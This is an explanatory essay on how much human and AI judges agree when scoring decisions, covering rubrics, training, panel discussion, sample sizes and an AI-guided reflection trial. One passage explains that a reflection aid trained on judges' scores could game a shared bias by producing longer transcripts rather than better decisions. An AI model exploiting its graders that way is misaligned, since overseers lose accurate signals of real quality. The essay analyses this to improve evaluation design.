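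Nobody can properly divide that 60% between stable differences and occasion error, because no physician judged the same case twice. One result suggests that some of it, or of the criterion's share, is stable. When the researchers allowed each physician to be stricter on some criteria than on others, these differences accounted for about half of the 15.8% previously attributed to the criterion. C's insistence on disclaimers would be a difference of this kind. Borgohain and Mariathas also cite a study in which pathologists who looked at the same borderline breast biopsy twice repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. They suggest that occasion error might make up 20% to 40% of the leftover variation, but this is a guess based on a different task.

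Missing information had a clearer effect. Other physicians had labelled some of the prompts by whether they lacked context or were ambiguously worded, and by whether medicine had a settled answer. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases with missing context or ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. When the only uncertainty was medical, they disagreed in 13.4%, which is almost the same as with no uncertainty.

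The labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but they suggest that judges disagree partly because they fill in missing details with different assumptions, which is neither carelessness nor a difference in values. Psychiatrist B said much the same in the interview: "I might imagine a different person than you do." One judge may picture the planner with two small children and another may picture her living alone, and each may score correctly for the woman they imagined.

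### Three tests for a difference in values

A judge whose score reflects their values should give a similar score when asked again. If Ben's low score for the accountant becomes a 3 two months later, the first score did not reflect a firm conviction. According to *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025), researchers who label text for AI systems rarely report how consistent each person's answers are when they repeat the task, so most published disagreement has not been checked this way. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which surgeons considered the same 19 cases on two occasions. In 12 of the cases, at least a fifth of the answers changed.

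However, an unstable score doesn't prove that a judge has no relevant values. The judge may have changed their mind, or may hold two values that are almost evenly balanced in that case. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) asked people in ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should get a kidney. It warns that unstable answers could mislead AI tools trained on a single survey. A judge can also be stable about one part of a task and not another. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had an expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story. When the reader repeated the task months later, they divided the myths in much the same places but gave the segments different labels.

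A judge's stated reasons should also predict their scores, preferably for items they haven't seen. Before scoring starts, Cleo could write down that she values time with family above income. The builders could then check whether this predicts her scores for twenty new decisions better than her general leniency does. They could also change one detail at a time. If C's explanation is right, adding "I'm an AI, not a professional" to a reply should raise C's score for boundaries a lot and A's only a little. This would show that the disclaimer strongly affects C's score, but not whether C cares about it because of clinical values or the rubric's wording.

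In another version of this test, judges review their own reasons. For the *VariErr NLI* (2024) dataset, four people decided whether one sentence followed from another in 500 pairs, and explained each answer. Two months later, they read the answers and explanations without knowing whose they were, and said which made sense. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the researchers removed answers that the judges who gave them now rejected, so some of the disagreement had been error. It rose to 0.69 once the researchers took the other judges' objections into account, but part of that rise is automatic, because removing unpopular answers increases agreement whether or not they were wrong.

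*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same data. The odds that an answer differed from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous pairs as on other pairs, though this is somewhat circular because the paper used the answers to identify the ambiguous pairs. But the odds that people later rejected their own answer were about a third lower on ambiguous pairs. If most of the unusual answers had been slips, we would expect people to have rejected more of them.

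Finally, a difference in values should persist after the judges share the relevant facts. A and C may disagree about disclaimers only because C thinks users forget they are talking to an AI and A thinks they don't. Researchers could check whether users forget. Similarly, Ada might raise her score for the planner after learning that the city rehires former staff. But the people who judged everyday dilemmas hardly agreed more after reading a consequence of each option. Judges should give their second scores in private, since otherwise they may agree out of politeness.

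| Same score when repeated? | Do stated reasons predict new scores? | Does the gap remain after sharing facts? | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not worth testing yet | Not worth testing yet | Occasion error, or a close case |
| Yes | No | Yes | Habitual use of the scale, or a bias the judge hasn't noticed |
| Yes | Yes | No | Different assumptions, or different readings of the instructions |
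| Yes | Yes | Yes | A difference in values |

Even the conclusion in the last row is only probable, because a stubborn judge with a false belief could pass all three tests. The psychiatrists' disagreement about boundaries would probably pass the repetition test, but nobody has applied the other two to it.

### Keeping the spread of scores

If judges differ in their values, an average can hide what they think. When psychiatrist A gives a reply 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C gives it 2, the average is 3. In the rubric, a 3 means the reply has a partial disclaimer but is still slightly too directive, and neither psychiatrist judged it that way.

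Supporters of perspectivist annotation therefore want datasets to keep every judge's score. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that people often disagree because several answers are plausible, and that discarding their disagreement harms every later stage, from training a model to testing it. The builders of a reflection aid would record the planner's scores of 2, 4 and 5, and who gave each one, instead of the average, 3.67.

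In jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model learns to predict how each judge would score a new item. The developers then choose a jury, for example six people who have left secure jobs and six who have stayed in them, and the system combines the jury's predicted scores. Jafari and colleagues recommend methods of this kind, and also recommend that experts declare their outlook before scoring. They suggest sending the items that experts disagree about most to a human reviewer.

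Some medical researchers keep the disagreement among judges for a different reason. Equipoise, which is real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better, is a common ethical justification for assigning patients to treatments at random. *Measuring clinical uncertainty and equipoise by applying the agreement study methodology* (Fahed, Darsaut and colleagues, 2020) proposes measuring it with agreement studies. In the paper's example, 86 French specialists read the records of 41 stroke patients and decided whether to remove the clot through a catheter. Earlier trials clearly supported the procedure for about a third of the patients, another third were unlikely candidates, and the rest fell in between.

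Some neurologists chose the procedure for 30% of the patients and others for 90%. In more than a third of the cases, at least a third of the specialists disagreed with the rest. When 20 of them judged the patients again, at least five changed their decision in 7 of the 41 cases. Fahed and colleagues think these reversals happened because nobody knew which option was best, not because the specialists were careless. They think the right response was a new trial rather than a search for the reasons behind each opinion.

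That makes sense for strokes, because nearly every patient wants to survive with as little disability as possible. It works less well for the planner. Her judges could learn from a trial such as Levitt's coin tosses how people tend to fare after quitting, and some might change their scores. But two judges could agree completely about her likely income, hours and happiness and still disagree about whether interesting work is worth the risk.

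The main objection to keeping the spread is that somebody eventually has to act. The builders must release one version of the aid, and a list of scores doesn't determine which. Suppose a decision passes if its average score is at least 3.5. The planner's decision passes with Ada, Ben and Cleo's first scores of 2, 4 and 5, but fails with their second scores of 2, 4 and 4. If the rule instead requires two of the three judges to give at least a 4, the decision passes both times. If any score below 3 is a veto, it fails both times.

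Jury learning still requires this choice, because whoever picks the jurors largely decides the result. Letting C veto any reply with a 2 for boundaries, which may seem cautious for mental health advice, would fail at least 332 of the 360 replies. The builders would then be applying C's standard to everyone, including users who might stop reading at the disclaimer.

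## Raising agreement with standards, training, discussion and more judges

Before letting one judge's standard decide, the builders could try to increase agreement by writing down what earns each score, training the judges, having them discuss their scores, or recruiting more of them. These remedies address different parts of the disagreement, and some raise measured agreement without making the scores better.

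### Written standards

Written standards mainly reduce pattern differences, at least those that arise because judges read the question differently or weigh the same things differently. A list of yes-or-no criteria reduces these differences most because, as with a coding scheme, someone other than the judge decides how much each criterion counts.

At Google, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a list, called RubricsTree, to evaluate an AI system that answers people's health questions using data from wearable sensors. Nine people, led by a physician, read about 4,000 real questions and wrote more than 100 criteria. An AI evaluator picks the criteria relevant to a question and decides whether the answer meets each one. Its ICC with a panel of six experts was 0.876, and its kappa was 0.787. An older automated method, which gives overall scores based on broad principles, had an ICC of 0.291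 and a kappa of 0.431.

These figures describe agreement between a machine and experts. They don't show whether the list would make two experts agree more often, which the planner's builders need to know. Only one of the six experts was a physician, and the panel was not entirely separate from the one that wrote the criteria.

The new scores seem to be better as well as closer to the experts'. When Zhang and colleagues gave the health system false data, such as invented glucose readings, RubricsTree lowered the score in at least 97% of cases for every type of question, while the older method did so in 49% to 58%. But whether an answer fits someone's real glucose readings is a question of fact, unlike whether the planner gave enough thought to security.

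An experiment with exam questions suggests that judges agree much more when they are given the right answer. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six AI judges grade the same answers under three conditions. The ICC for a single judge was 0.880 with the official answer and detailed criteria, 0.888 with only the official answer, and 0.628 with neither. Lin did not test the criteria without the official answer, which would have been closer to the planner's case.

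Evidence about human judges is less encouraging. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), 15 people scored AI answers from 1 to 5 after half an hour of training, using a detailed rubric and a sample answer worth full marks. Two people gave the same score only 52.2% of the time and differed by more than two points 17.1% of the time. *Consultation Checklists* (2022) reports much higher agreement when people checked medical notes item by item than in earlier work that counted errors, but notes that the two sets of data are not directly comparable. The physicians who judged patients' capacity under named legal standards also agreed more, though their patients may have been easier to judge.

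#### Agreement by decree

Criteria can also end a dispute just by picking a side. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a rubric for a question about a child who refuses to donate bone marrow to save her mother. To meet one essential criterion, an answer must clearly state that nobody should override the child's refusal. People who have thought hard about such cases disagree, so judges who follow the rubric will agree only because its author has already decided the question. (Even then, AI judges differed greatly in how severely they marked an answer that said the opposite.)

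Having other experts review the criteria can catch some of this. For *PRBench* (2025), experts in law and finance wrote criteria for judging AI answers, and independent experts agreed with 93.9% of them. But an expert who agrees with a criterion might not have included it or given it the same weight.

The weights can also settle disputes, but less visibly. RubricsTree divides the total weight equally between the main branches of its list, then equally within each branch. Suppose a rubric for the planner's conversation has one branch with ten criteria about facts and another with two about values. Each values criterion then counts for 25% of the score and each facts criterion for 5%. If somebody splits the facts branch into two main branches to make the list tidier, facts rise from half of the score to two-thirds, although nobody has argued that they matter more.

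Judges may also agree more just because they score under the same headings. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three AI models judge pieces of writing. When each model wrote its own criteria, their scores correlated at only about 0.24. Giving them the same five headings, such as content and style, restored 62% of the total agreement, even though each model still interpreted the headings independently.

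The main drawback of written standards is the work of writing them, and a shorter list may leave out what matters most. Some criteria will still require judgment. *Autorubric* (2026) found disagreement in 27.9% of cases for criteria on critical analysis, compared with 21.5% for criteria on whether an answer mentions something.

### Training

Training can reduce differences in leniency by teaching judges what each score should mean. Two Swiss studies tested this with psychiatrists who estimate, from 0 to 100%, how much people with mental disorders can work. Insurers use these estimates to calculate disability benefits. Without a standard procedure, such assessments typically have a reliability of about 0.4. Kunz, von Allmen and colleagues (2019), in *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability*, hoped to raise it to 0.6.

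For the first study, the psychiatrists learned a structured interview that focuses on what patients can still do at work. *Use of a structured functional evaluation process for independent medical evaluations* (Bachmann, de Boer and colleagues, 2016) describes the plan for three three-hour meetings, with practice on the psychiatrists' own patients in between. Government changes delayed the study, and on average 404 days passed between training and rating. The second study doubled the training hours, added practice in applying the rating rules, and cut the delay to 41 days. In both studies, one psychiatrist interviewed each patient and three others watched a video of the interview. The table gives the variances for two questions: how far patients could do their last job, and how far they could do other suitable work.

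| | Last job, first study | Last job, second study | Other work, first study | Other work, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists (leniency) | 263 | 76 | 88 | 50 |
| Patients (real differences, as psychiatrists see them) | 414 | 495 | 457 | 292 |
| Everything else | 415 | 493 | 515 | 328 |
| ICC, one psychiatrist | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Pairs of ratings within 25 points of each other | 52% | 62% | 62% | 74% |

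For the last job, leniency fell from 24% of the variance to 7%, which was the aim of the training, but "everything else", which combines pattern differences and occasion error, did not fall. Even with leniency removed completely, the ICC in the first study would have been only 414 / (414 + 415), or 0.50.

For other work, the main outcome, the ICC hardly changed even though the psychiatrists' ratings of each patient moved closer together. Ratings of different patients had also become more alike, so the psychiatrists were no better at distinguishing one patient from another. If the patients had varied as much as in the first study, the ICC would have been 457 / (457 + 50 + 328), or 0.55. The second group of patients may really have been more similar, or the training may have taught psychiatrists to avoid extreme ratings. Training could similarly bring the planner's judges closer together by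 teaching them to give nearly everyone a 3.

Kunz and colleagues did not assign psychiatrists to the two kinds of training at random, and the second study reused the 15 videos from the first study that showed the best interviews. We therefore can't be sure that the extra training caused the improvement. Neither study had an untrained group, so we also can't be sure that the shorter training had any effect.

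The psychiatrists' confidence didn't indicate how well they agreed. In the first study, the estimates for five of the 30 patients ranged from no capacity for other work to full capacity, yet the psychiatrists rated their certainty at 7.2 out of 10 on average. Patients rated the second study's evaluations as fairer (9.4 out of 10, compared with 8.0), which may be a good reason to train psychiatrists even if reliability doesn't improve.

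Training can't do much if judges' stable habits are not the main problem. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews of grant applications in Norway. Reviewers' stable tendencies accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, compared with 24.1% for the applications. The researchers conclude that changing reviewers' behaviour alone is unlikely to improve reliability much. Their measure may understate leniency because it captures how far each reviewer's score was from the average, but not whether it was above or below. But they also cite a Norwegian funder where the reliability of a single reviewer was just 0.29 after an attempt to raise agreement.

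### Discussion

It seems natural to let judges discuss their disagreements, since one may have missed something in the record and another may have misunderstood the question. In one experiment, 13 physicians did 741 reviews of the records of 95 hospital patients who had suffered serious problems such as kidney failure. Each physician rated how far medical care had caused the problem and how good the care had been. The physicians then discussed their differences in pairs, cleared up factual discrepancies and rated the record again. The table gives the reliability of their ratings between members of the same pair and between members of different pairs.

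| Question | Same pair, before | Same pair, after | Different pairs, before | Different pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did medical care cause the problem? | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| How good was the care overall? | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The discussions mainly moved partners towards each other. If they had mostly corrected mistakes, different pairs should also have moved towards the same answer. Suppose one pair scores a case 2 and 4 and settles on 3, while another pair scores it 4 and 6 and settles on 5. The partners in each pair now agree, but the pairs are still two points apart.

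Discussion seems to have achieved even less than simple averaging would have. The average of two scores that correlate at 0.35 has (1 + 0.35) / 2, or 0.675, of the variance of a single score, while its covariance with another pair's average stays the same. Averaging the partners' original scores for overall quality should therefore have raised the reliability between pairs from 0.14 to about 0.14 / 0.675, or 0.21. For the cause of the problem, the same calculation gives 0.49. After discussion, the figures were 0.17 and 0.40. (Partners also agreed more than strangers before they discussed a case, probably because they had already learned each other's standards.)

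Larger panels can show the same pattern. For *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recruited 42 experienced reviewers and formed four panels to assess the same pool of 25 applications for US cancer research grants. Reviewers within a panel agreed more after discussion, but the panels agreed less with one another. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) gives an alpha of 0.08 among the individual reviewers, 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between panels.

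These panels used a nine-point scale with labels such as "exceptional" and "outstanding" that nobody had defined. Members therefore spent part of the meeting discussing what the scores should mean, and their scores converged more when they spent more time on this. Each panel seems to have worked out its own version of the scale. The applications may also have been hard to rank, because funders had accepted 16 of the 25 on their first submission and the panels discussed only the applications with better preliminary scores.

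Judges can also come to agree for reasons that have less to do with the merits of the case. In *Applicants as reviewers*, one grant reviewer described the panel's verdict as "a social decision", and another said that a single difficult person could ruin a panel's fairness. Meetings are also expensive, and *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line.

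#### Do separate panels reach the same verdict?

Researchers have tested this most thoroughly for the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, which uses expert panels to decide when a medical procedure is worth its risks. Panel members rate written scenarios from 1 to 9, discuss them and rate them again, but don't have to reach a consensus. According to *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*, a procedure counts as appropriate if the median rating is between 7 and 9 and the ratings are not too far apart.

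In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) formed three panels of nine experts for each of two procedures, hysterectomy and operations to restore blood flow to the heart. Agreement among the three panels on inappropriate use, measured by three-way kappa, was 0.51 for hysterectomy and 0.52 for the heart operations. It was 0.83 on when the heart operations were necessary. When the researchers applied the panels' ratings to real patients, the share of operations classed as inappropriate varied by 100%, depending on the panel. They consider the ratings useful for comparing groups but advise against using them alone to decide how to treat an individual patient. Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues (2012) later reviewed studies of the method and reached the conclusion in their title, *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability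 and validity*.

These panels agreed much better than the pairs of physicians, but discussion may not be the reason. Taking the median of nine ratings removes much of the individual error even without discussion. When physicians rated quality of care, reviewers from different pairs had a reliability of 0.14 before discussion. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of nine such ratings, made separately, would have a reliability of 0.59. Other researchers compared panels that rated by post with panels that met and found kappas of 0.57 to 0.76, about the same as between panels that had all met.

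The choice of panel members also matters. In *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery* (1999), three panels rated 2,894 scenarios, with a weighted kappa of 0.53. A panel of only eye surgeons and other ophthalmologists considered surgery inappropriate in 0.4% of the scenarios, compared with about 7% for each of the two mixed-specialty panels. The ophthalmologists may have known more about the benefits, or they may have favored their own procedure too much, and longer discussion among themselves would probably not have shown which.

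A consensus score is therefore one score from one panel, however many people sat on it. If the builders of the reflection aid want judges to deliberate, they should send some conversations to a second panel and measure how well the two panels agree. They could also limit discussion to correcting facts. A judge who overlooked the planner's savings should hear about them. Every judge could then score again in private, and the builders could average the new scores.

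### More judges

Adding judges reduces every part of the disagreement that varies independently from judge to judge, whether it comes from leniency, pattern differences or occasion error. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the number of judges needed to reach a given reliability. In the study of three psychiatrists, the single-judge reliability was 0.27, so reaching 0.80 would take (0.80 × 0.73) / (0.27 × 0.20) = 10.8 judges, rounded up to 11. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

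| Reliability of one judge | Judges needed for 0.70 | Judges needed for 0.80 | Judges needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 15 | 25 | 56 |
| 0.27 | 7 | 11 | 25 |
| 0.44 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

If reading and scoring a conversation like the planner's takes 20 minutes, 11 judges would need about 367 hours to score 100 conversations. If better standards or training raised the reliability of one judge from 0.27 to 0.44, six judges would be enough, and they would need 200 hours. The builders could therefore spend up to 167 hours of judges' time on the improvement without losing time overall, and each further batch of conversations would add to the savings.

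As with the ratings of faces, though, averaging would leave any bias that the judges share. Suppose that of the 27% of variation the judges have in common, 18 points reflect the real quality of a decision and 9 points reflect a shared liking for long transcripts that has nothing to do with quality. The correlation between the average of k judges and real quality is then:

√0.18 / √(0.27 + 0.73/k)

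This gives a correlation with quality of 0.42 for one judge and 0.73 for eleven. With more judges, the reliability would approach 1, but the correlation would never exceed 0.82. A larger shared bias would lower that limit.

Song and colleagues describe an extreme case in which three AI judges read an investor pitch for a company that planned to sell private tutoring to schoolchildren in China. All three scored it above 9 out of 10 and praised features such as its formatting and confident projections. None mentioned that China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021. Using a hundred similar judges would probably not have changed the average much.

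The researchers then had the judges recall relevant knowledge before scoring. One judge lowered its score to 6.5 and another to 3.7, while the third still gave 9.9. Agreement fell sharply, but two of the three scores were now more sensible. The planner might gain more from using a few judges with different backgrounds, or from giving the judges a fact sheet about small firms and public pensions, than from adding ten judges who all think alike.

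### Comparing two at a time

Judges could also choose the better of two items instead of rating each on a scale, as they did with the explanations of logic puzzles. This removes the effect of some judges being more lenient than others. In comparative judgment, software combines many such choices into a ranking. It usually gives items A and B values a and b such that the probability of a judge preferring A is e^(a−b) / (1 + e^(a−b)). If A's value is higher by 1, judges should choose A about 73% of the time.

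*Howzat?* (Brown, Weill-Tessier and colleagues, 2024) used this method to rank hints for students who were stuck on a programming problem. For each of four problems, at least eight teachers compared pairs of hints from a set of 25, some written by people and some by AI models. The teachers had no detailed rubric. With about 250 comparisons per problem, the rankings had reliabilities of 0.60, 0.73, 0.76 and 0.76. These figures describe a whole panel's ranking, so they are comparable to the ICC for the judges' average, not for a single judge.

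The method does not necessarily take less work. Brown and colleagues cite a review that found expert judges need to see each item 26 to 37 times to reach a reliability of 0.90. For 100 conversations, that is at least 1,300 comparisons, or 2,600 readings. By the table above, 25 judges with a single-judge reliability of 0.27 could reach the same reliability with 2,500 readings. Choosing pairs adaptively, so that judges spend more time on close cases, can reduce the number of comparisons.

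The method also suits short hints better than long conversations. The teachers decided so quickly that they probably didn't read most hints in full. That may be reasonable for a hint, since a student might not read a long one either. But a judge comparing two hour-long conversations may also look for a shortcut, such as choosing the longer one.

Asking judges to compare two options doesn't always produce more agreement than asking them to assess each one separately. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three AI models judged research plans both ways. Kappa was 0.37 to 0.42 on yes-or-no criteria, but only 0.04 to 0.12 for some pairs of judges when they chose between two plans. Part of the gap may be due to lopsided choices, which can lower kappa even when raw agreement is high, as it was on some of the qualities they compared.

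Pattern differences also remain. Two judges may easily agree on which of two conversations about joining a friend's firm shows better reasoning. But to decide whether the planner or the accountant who refused a promotion made the better choice, they must weigh interesting work against time with one's children, and may disagree as much as they did on the scale.

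## Using judges' ratings to test an AI reflection aid

How much the judges need to agree depends on what the builders want to do with the scores. They might compare the average scores of people who did and didn't use the aid, tell the planner that her decision is poor, or train the aid to raise the scores.

### Three uses of a score

Comparing averages can work even when judges disagree a lot, because their random errors partly cancel out over hundreds of people. But the trial has to be larger than it would be if the judges agreed more.

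Averaging over people does not make a verdict on one person more reliable. Suppose a decision counts as poor if a very large panel would put it in the worst tenth, and scores follow a bell curve. If a single judge with a reliability of 0.27 puts the planner's decision in the worst tenth, there is only about a 34% chance that it belongs there. The chance is 49% with three judges and 68% with eleven. *The reliability paradox* cites a standard of at least 0.7, and ideally 0.9, for the reliability of cognitive tests used in developing treatments. A reliability near 0.9 seems right for ratings used to tell a person that she is about to make a mistake.

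In training, random errors also tend to average out over many examples, but the aid can learn to exploit any bias the judges share. In the earlier example, 18% of the variation in scores reflects the quality of decisions and 9% reflects the judges' liking for long transcripts. Improving a decision by one standard deviation would raise its expected score by √0.18, or 0.42 standard deviations, while lengthening the transcript by one standard deviation would raise it by √0.09, or 0.30. Keeping someone typing is much easier than improving her decision, so training would probably produce longer transcripts first. Closer agreement among the judges would not help if they still liked long transcripts as much.

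### What unreliable ratings cost a trial

Suppose the aid really improves decisions by 0.4 standard deviations, which *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* uses as a default for planning. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, a trial with two equal arms needs about this many people in each:

people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / effect² = 15.7 / effect²

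With perfect ratings, that is 15.7 / 0.16, or 98 people. Judges' errors don't change the average difference between the arms, but they spread the scores out, so the difference becomes smaller relative to the spread. If T is the variance from real differences between decisions and E is the error variance, the standard deviation grows from √T to √(T + E). The ratio of the two is the square root of the reliability, which gives:

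observed effect = true effect × √reliability

With one judge, whose ratings have a reliability of 0.27, the observed effect is 0.4 × √0.27, or 0.21, and the trial needs 363 people per arm. Dividing the sample size per arm needed with perfect ratings by the reliability gives the same number. *A note on statistical repeatability and study design for high-throughput assays* (Nicholson and Holmes, 2016) derives the same rule for laboratory measurements.

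| Judges per person | Reliability of their average | Observed effect | People per arm | Ratings in the whole trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ratings | 1.00 | 0.40 | 98 | – |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 363 | 726 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 187 | 1,122 |
| 11 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 122 | 2,684 |

Having more judges rate each person reduces the number of participants a study needs but increases the total number of ratings. People who are about to decide whether to leave a job are hard to recruit, so using three judges per person may well be cheaper overall than using one.

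All of this assumes that a judge's error on one person's decision is unrelated to the errors on other people's decisions and to which arm the person was in.

### Keeping judges' errors out of the comparison

The easiest way to violate that assumption is to give each arm its own judge. In the reviews of British hospital deaths, leniency accounted for 14% of the variation in scores, which makes the typical gap in leniency between two randomly chosen judges √(2 × 0.14), or 0.53 standard deviations. If one judge read everything from the aid's users and another read everything from the control group, the measured difference between the arms would include that gap. The gap is more than twice the observed effect of 0.21, and recruiting more participants would not reduce it. If each judge reads equal numbers from both arms, differences in leniency cancel out.

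Judges should also not know which arm they are reading. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a review of research on medical trials, found some evidence that trials exaggerate benefits when the people assessing outcomes know who got the treatment. One study it covers compared assessors who knew with assessors who didn't, within the same trials. On subjective scales, those who knew reported effects 0.2 standard deviations larger (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.4). Blinding is normal practice in research on talking therapies. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* covers 52 trials. All 18 that relied on assessors' ratings reported blinding the assessors, though five did not say how.

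Blinding doesn't help if judges prefer the writing style of the aid's users. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the algebra for a similar case. If judges score people in the aid group too high by b/2 and people in the control group too low by b/2, their errors average zero overall, but the estimated effect is too large by b.

Even annotators who label most records correctly can produce a wrong estimate of an effect. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a drug trial with 10,000 patients in which the true effect on side effects was 1.0. An annotator who labelled 85% of the records correctly and made random mistakes produced an estimate of 0.62. Two annotators who labelled about 94% correctly, but missed more side effects in one arm than in the other, produced estimates of 0.37 and 1.43.

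Judges may also differ in how much they like what the aid does. If the standard deviation between judges is 0.2, these differences alone give a trial with three judges a standard error of 0.2 / √3, or 0.12, however many people take part. With twelve judges, the standard error falls to 0.06. The builders should therefore spread the work over many judges, even if only three read each person's decision.

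### A trial of AI-guided reflection

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial at Google DeepMind, did much of this well. It had 1,173 participants in the US, in 391 groups of three. Each person read a neutral summary of one policy: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters.

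Participants then spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Those in 128 groups talked to a chatbot instructed to stay neutral and help them explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might argue. Those in another 132 groups answered the same questions alone in writing, and those in the remaining 131 groups watched an unrelated video. Each group then discussed its policy by text for ten minutes without AI.

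A language model scored every relevant message on an adapted version of the Discourse Quality Index, the coding scheme for parliamentary speeches, and the researchers averaged each group's scores. Groups that had reflected with the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the written-reflection groups. Both differences were significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.026 and 0.039), but both estimates are imprecise. The difference from the video groups, for example, was 0.23 points on the index, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.39. Written reflection had no detectable effect (0.05 standard deviations).

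The benefit was concentrated in groups whose members started with opposing views. The chatbot's effect compared with the video was 0.38 in these 303 groups and 0.04 in the other 88, though 88 groups are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The results also don't show which aspect of the discussions improved. The researchers compared each pair of the three conditions on each of the index's seven parts, and only one of these 21 comparisons had a p value below 0.05, which is about what chance would produce.

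The chatbot doesn't seem to have pushed people towards one side. People's opinions moved about as far in all three conditions, and in the same average direction, although those who used the chatbot did more of their rethinking before the discussion.

The most useful feature of the design for the planner's builders is that the scores are for what people later wrote to each other without the chatbot. Any aid can make its own transcript look thoughtful by asking thoughtful questions, so it is more impressive if people reason better when they are no longer using it.

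#### Who scored the messages

The same model, Gemma 4, guided the reflection and scored the discussions. Seven minutes with Gemma could have taught people to write in a way that Gemma rates highly, which would have raised their scores without improving their discussions. The chatbot's instructions also overlap with the index, since both concern reasons and opposing arguments. But people who reflected in writing answered the same questions and hardly improved, so the overlap alone can't explain the result.

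Li and colleagues checked the scores in three ways. First, Gemma scored every message three times. The ICC for the group scores was 0.95, which shows that Gemma is consistent but not that its scores are right. Second, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored every message, and its group scores had a correlation of 0.88 and an ICC of 0.79 with Gemma's. That is reassuring, but both are Google models and may share some biases. Third, three people scored each of 108 messages. The table compares Gemma's scores for individual messages with Gemini's and with the median of the three human scores.

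| Part of the index | Exact match with Gemini | ICC with Gemini | Exact match with people | ICC with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 76.2% | 0.81 | 60.7% | 0.67 |
| Consensus-building | 90.0% | 0.77 | 51.7% | 0.59 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 79.4% | 0.77 | 42.7% | 0.43 |
| Content of justifications | 83.5% | 0.40 | 70.8% | 0.31 |
| Respect for groups | 92.6% | 0.29 | 73.0% | 0.04 |
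| Total score | 41.8% | 0.76 | 14.6% | 0.61 |

Respect for groups has the most exact matches with Gemini but the lowest ICC, which Li and colleagues attribute to most messages getting the same score on it. The two models would get roughly these figures if each found explicit respect in 56 of 1,000 messages, but only 19 of those messages were the same. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found the same pattern among AI judges that label nearly every response "safe".

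That explains the low ICC, but it doesn't make this part of the index more useful. An ICC of 0.04 with people means that Gemma's scores contain almost no information about which messages people consider respectful. Agreement with people is much higher for the total score, and among the seven parts it is highest for justification, which matters most for a reflection aid.

However, the human check is too small to rule out a bias in Gemma's scores towards the chatbot's users. It covered only 36 messages from each condition, 108 in total, and some of those were off topic. A sample of that size could easily miss a bias as large as the entire effect. The robustness checks on the main result changed the statistical model but still used Gemma's scores. Recalculating the effect from Gemini's scores would be an easy improvement, but having people score a few thousand messages would be better.

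### Counting perspectives on an ethical decision

Choi (2026), in *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making*, comes closer to the planner's case because participants had to say what they would do. They had to imagine being a manager who learns that their company is hiding a product defect from customers. Ten people had to respond without AI, ten could choose whether to use it, and nine had to use it.

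Three coders, who did not know who had used AI, counted the distinct perspectives in each response (such as legal, technical or customer) and the distinct arguments against the person's own position. The ICC for the average of the three coders was 0.817 for perspectives and 0.868 for counterarguments. The equivalent ICCs for a single coder are about 0.60 and 0.69, which are still good.

People who had to use AI mentioned 2.30 perspectives on average, compared with 0.87 in each of the other groups. The number of counterarguments did not differ significantly between groups. Nearly everyone concluded that the company should tell its customers, so judges who rated only the decision would have found almost no difference between the groups.

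With nine people in one group and ten in the other, the difference of 1.43 perspectives has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 2.8, so the true difference could be negligible or very large. Good agreement among the coders can't reduce this uncertainty, which comes from having so few participants. Choi also recruited each group separately instead of assigning people at random, so those who signed up for the AI version may have differed from the other group from the start.

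Even a larger randomised study would not establish what the extra perspectives mean, since people may just have repeated the chatbot's list, so Choi says that a higher count does not imply better reasoning. The pilot justifies a larger study and shows that coders can apply this kind of manual consistently.

### Language models as judges

Language models can score thousands of decisions within hours, so the builders may want to use them instead of a human panel. The models' ratings often agree closely, but this can be because they share a bias that people's ratings don't have.

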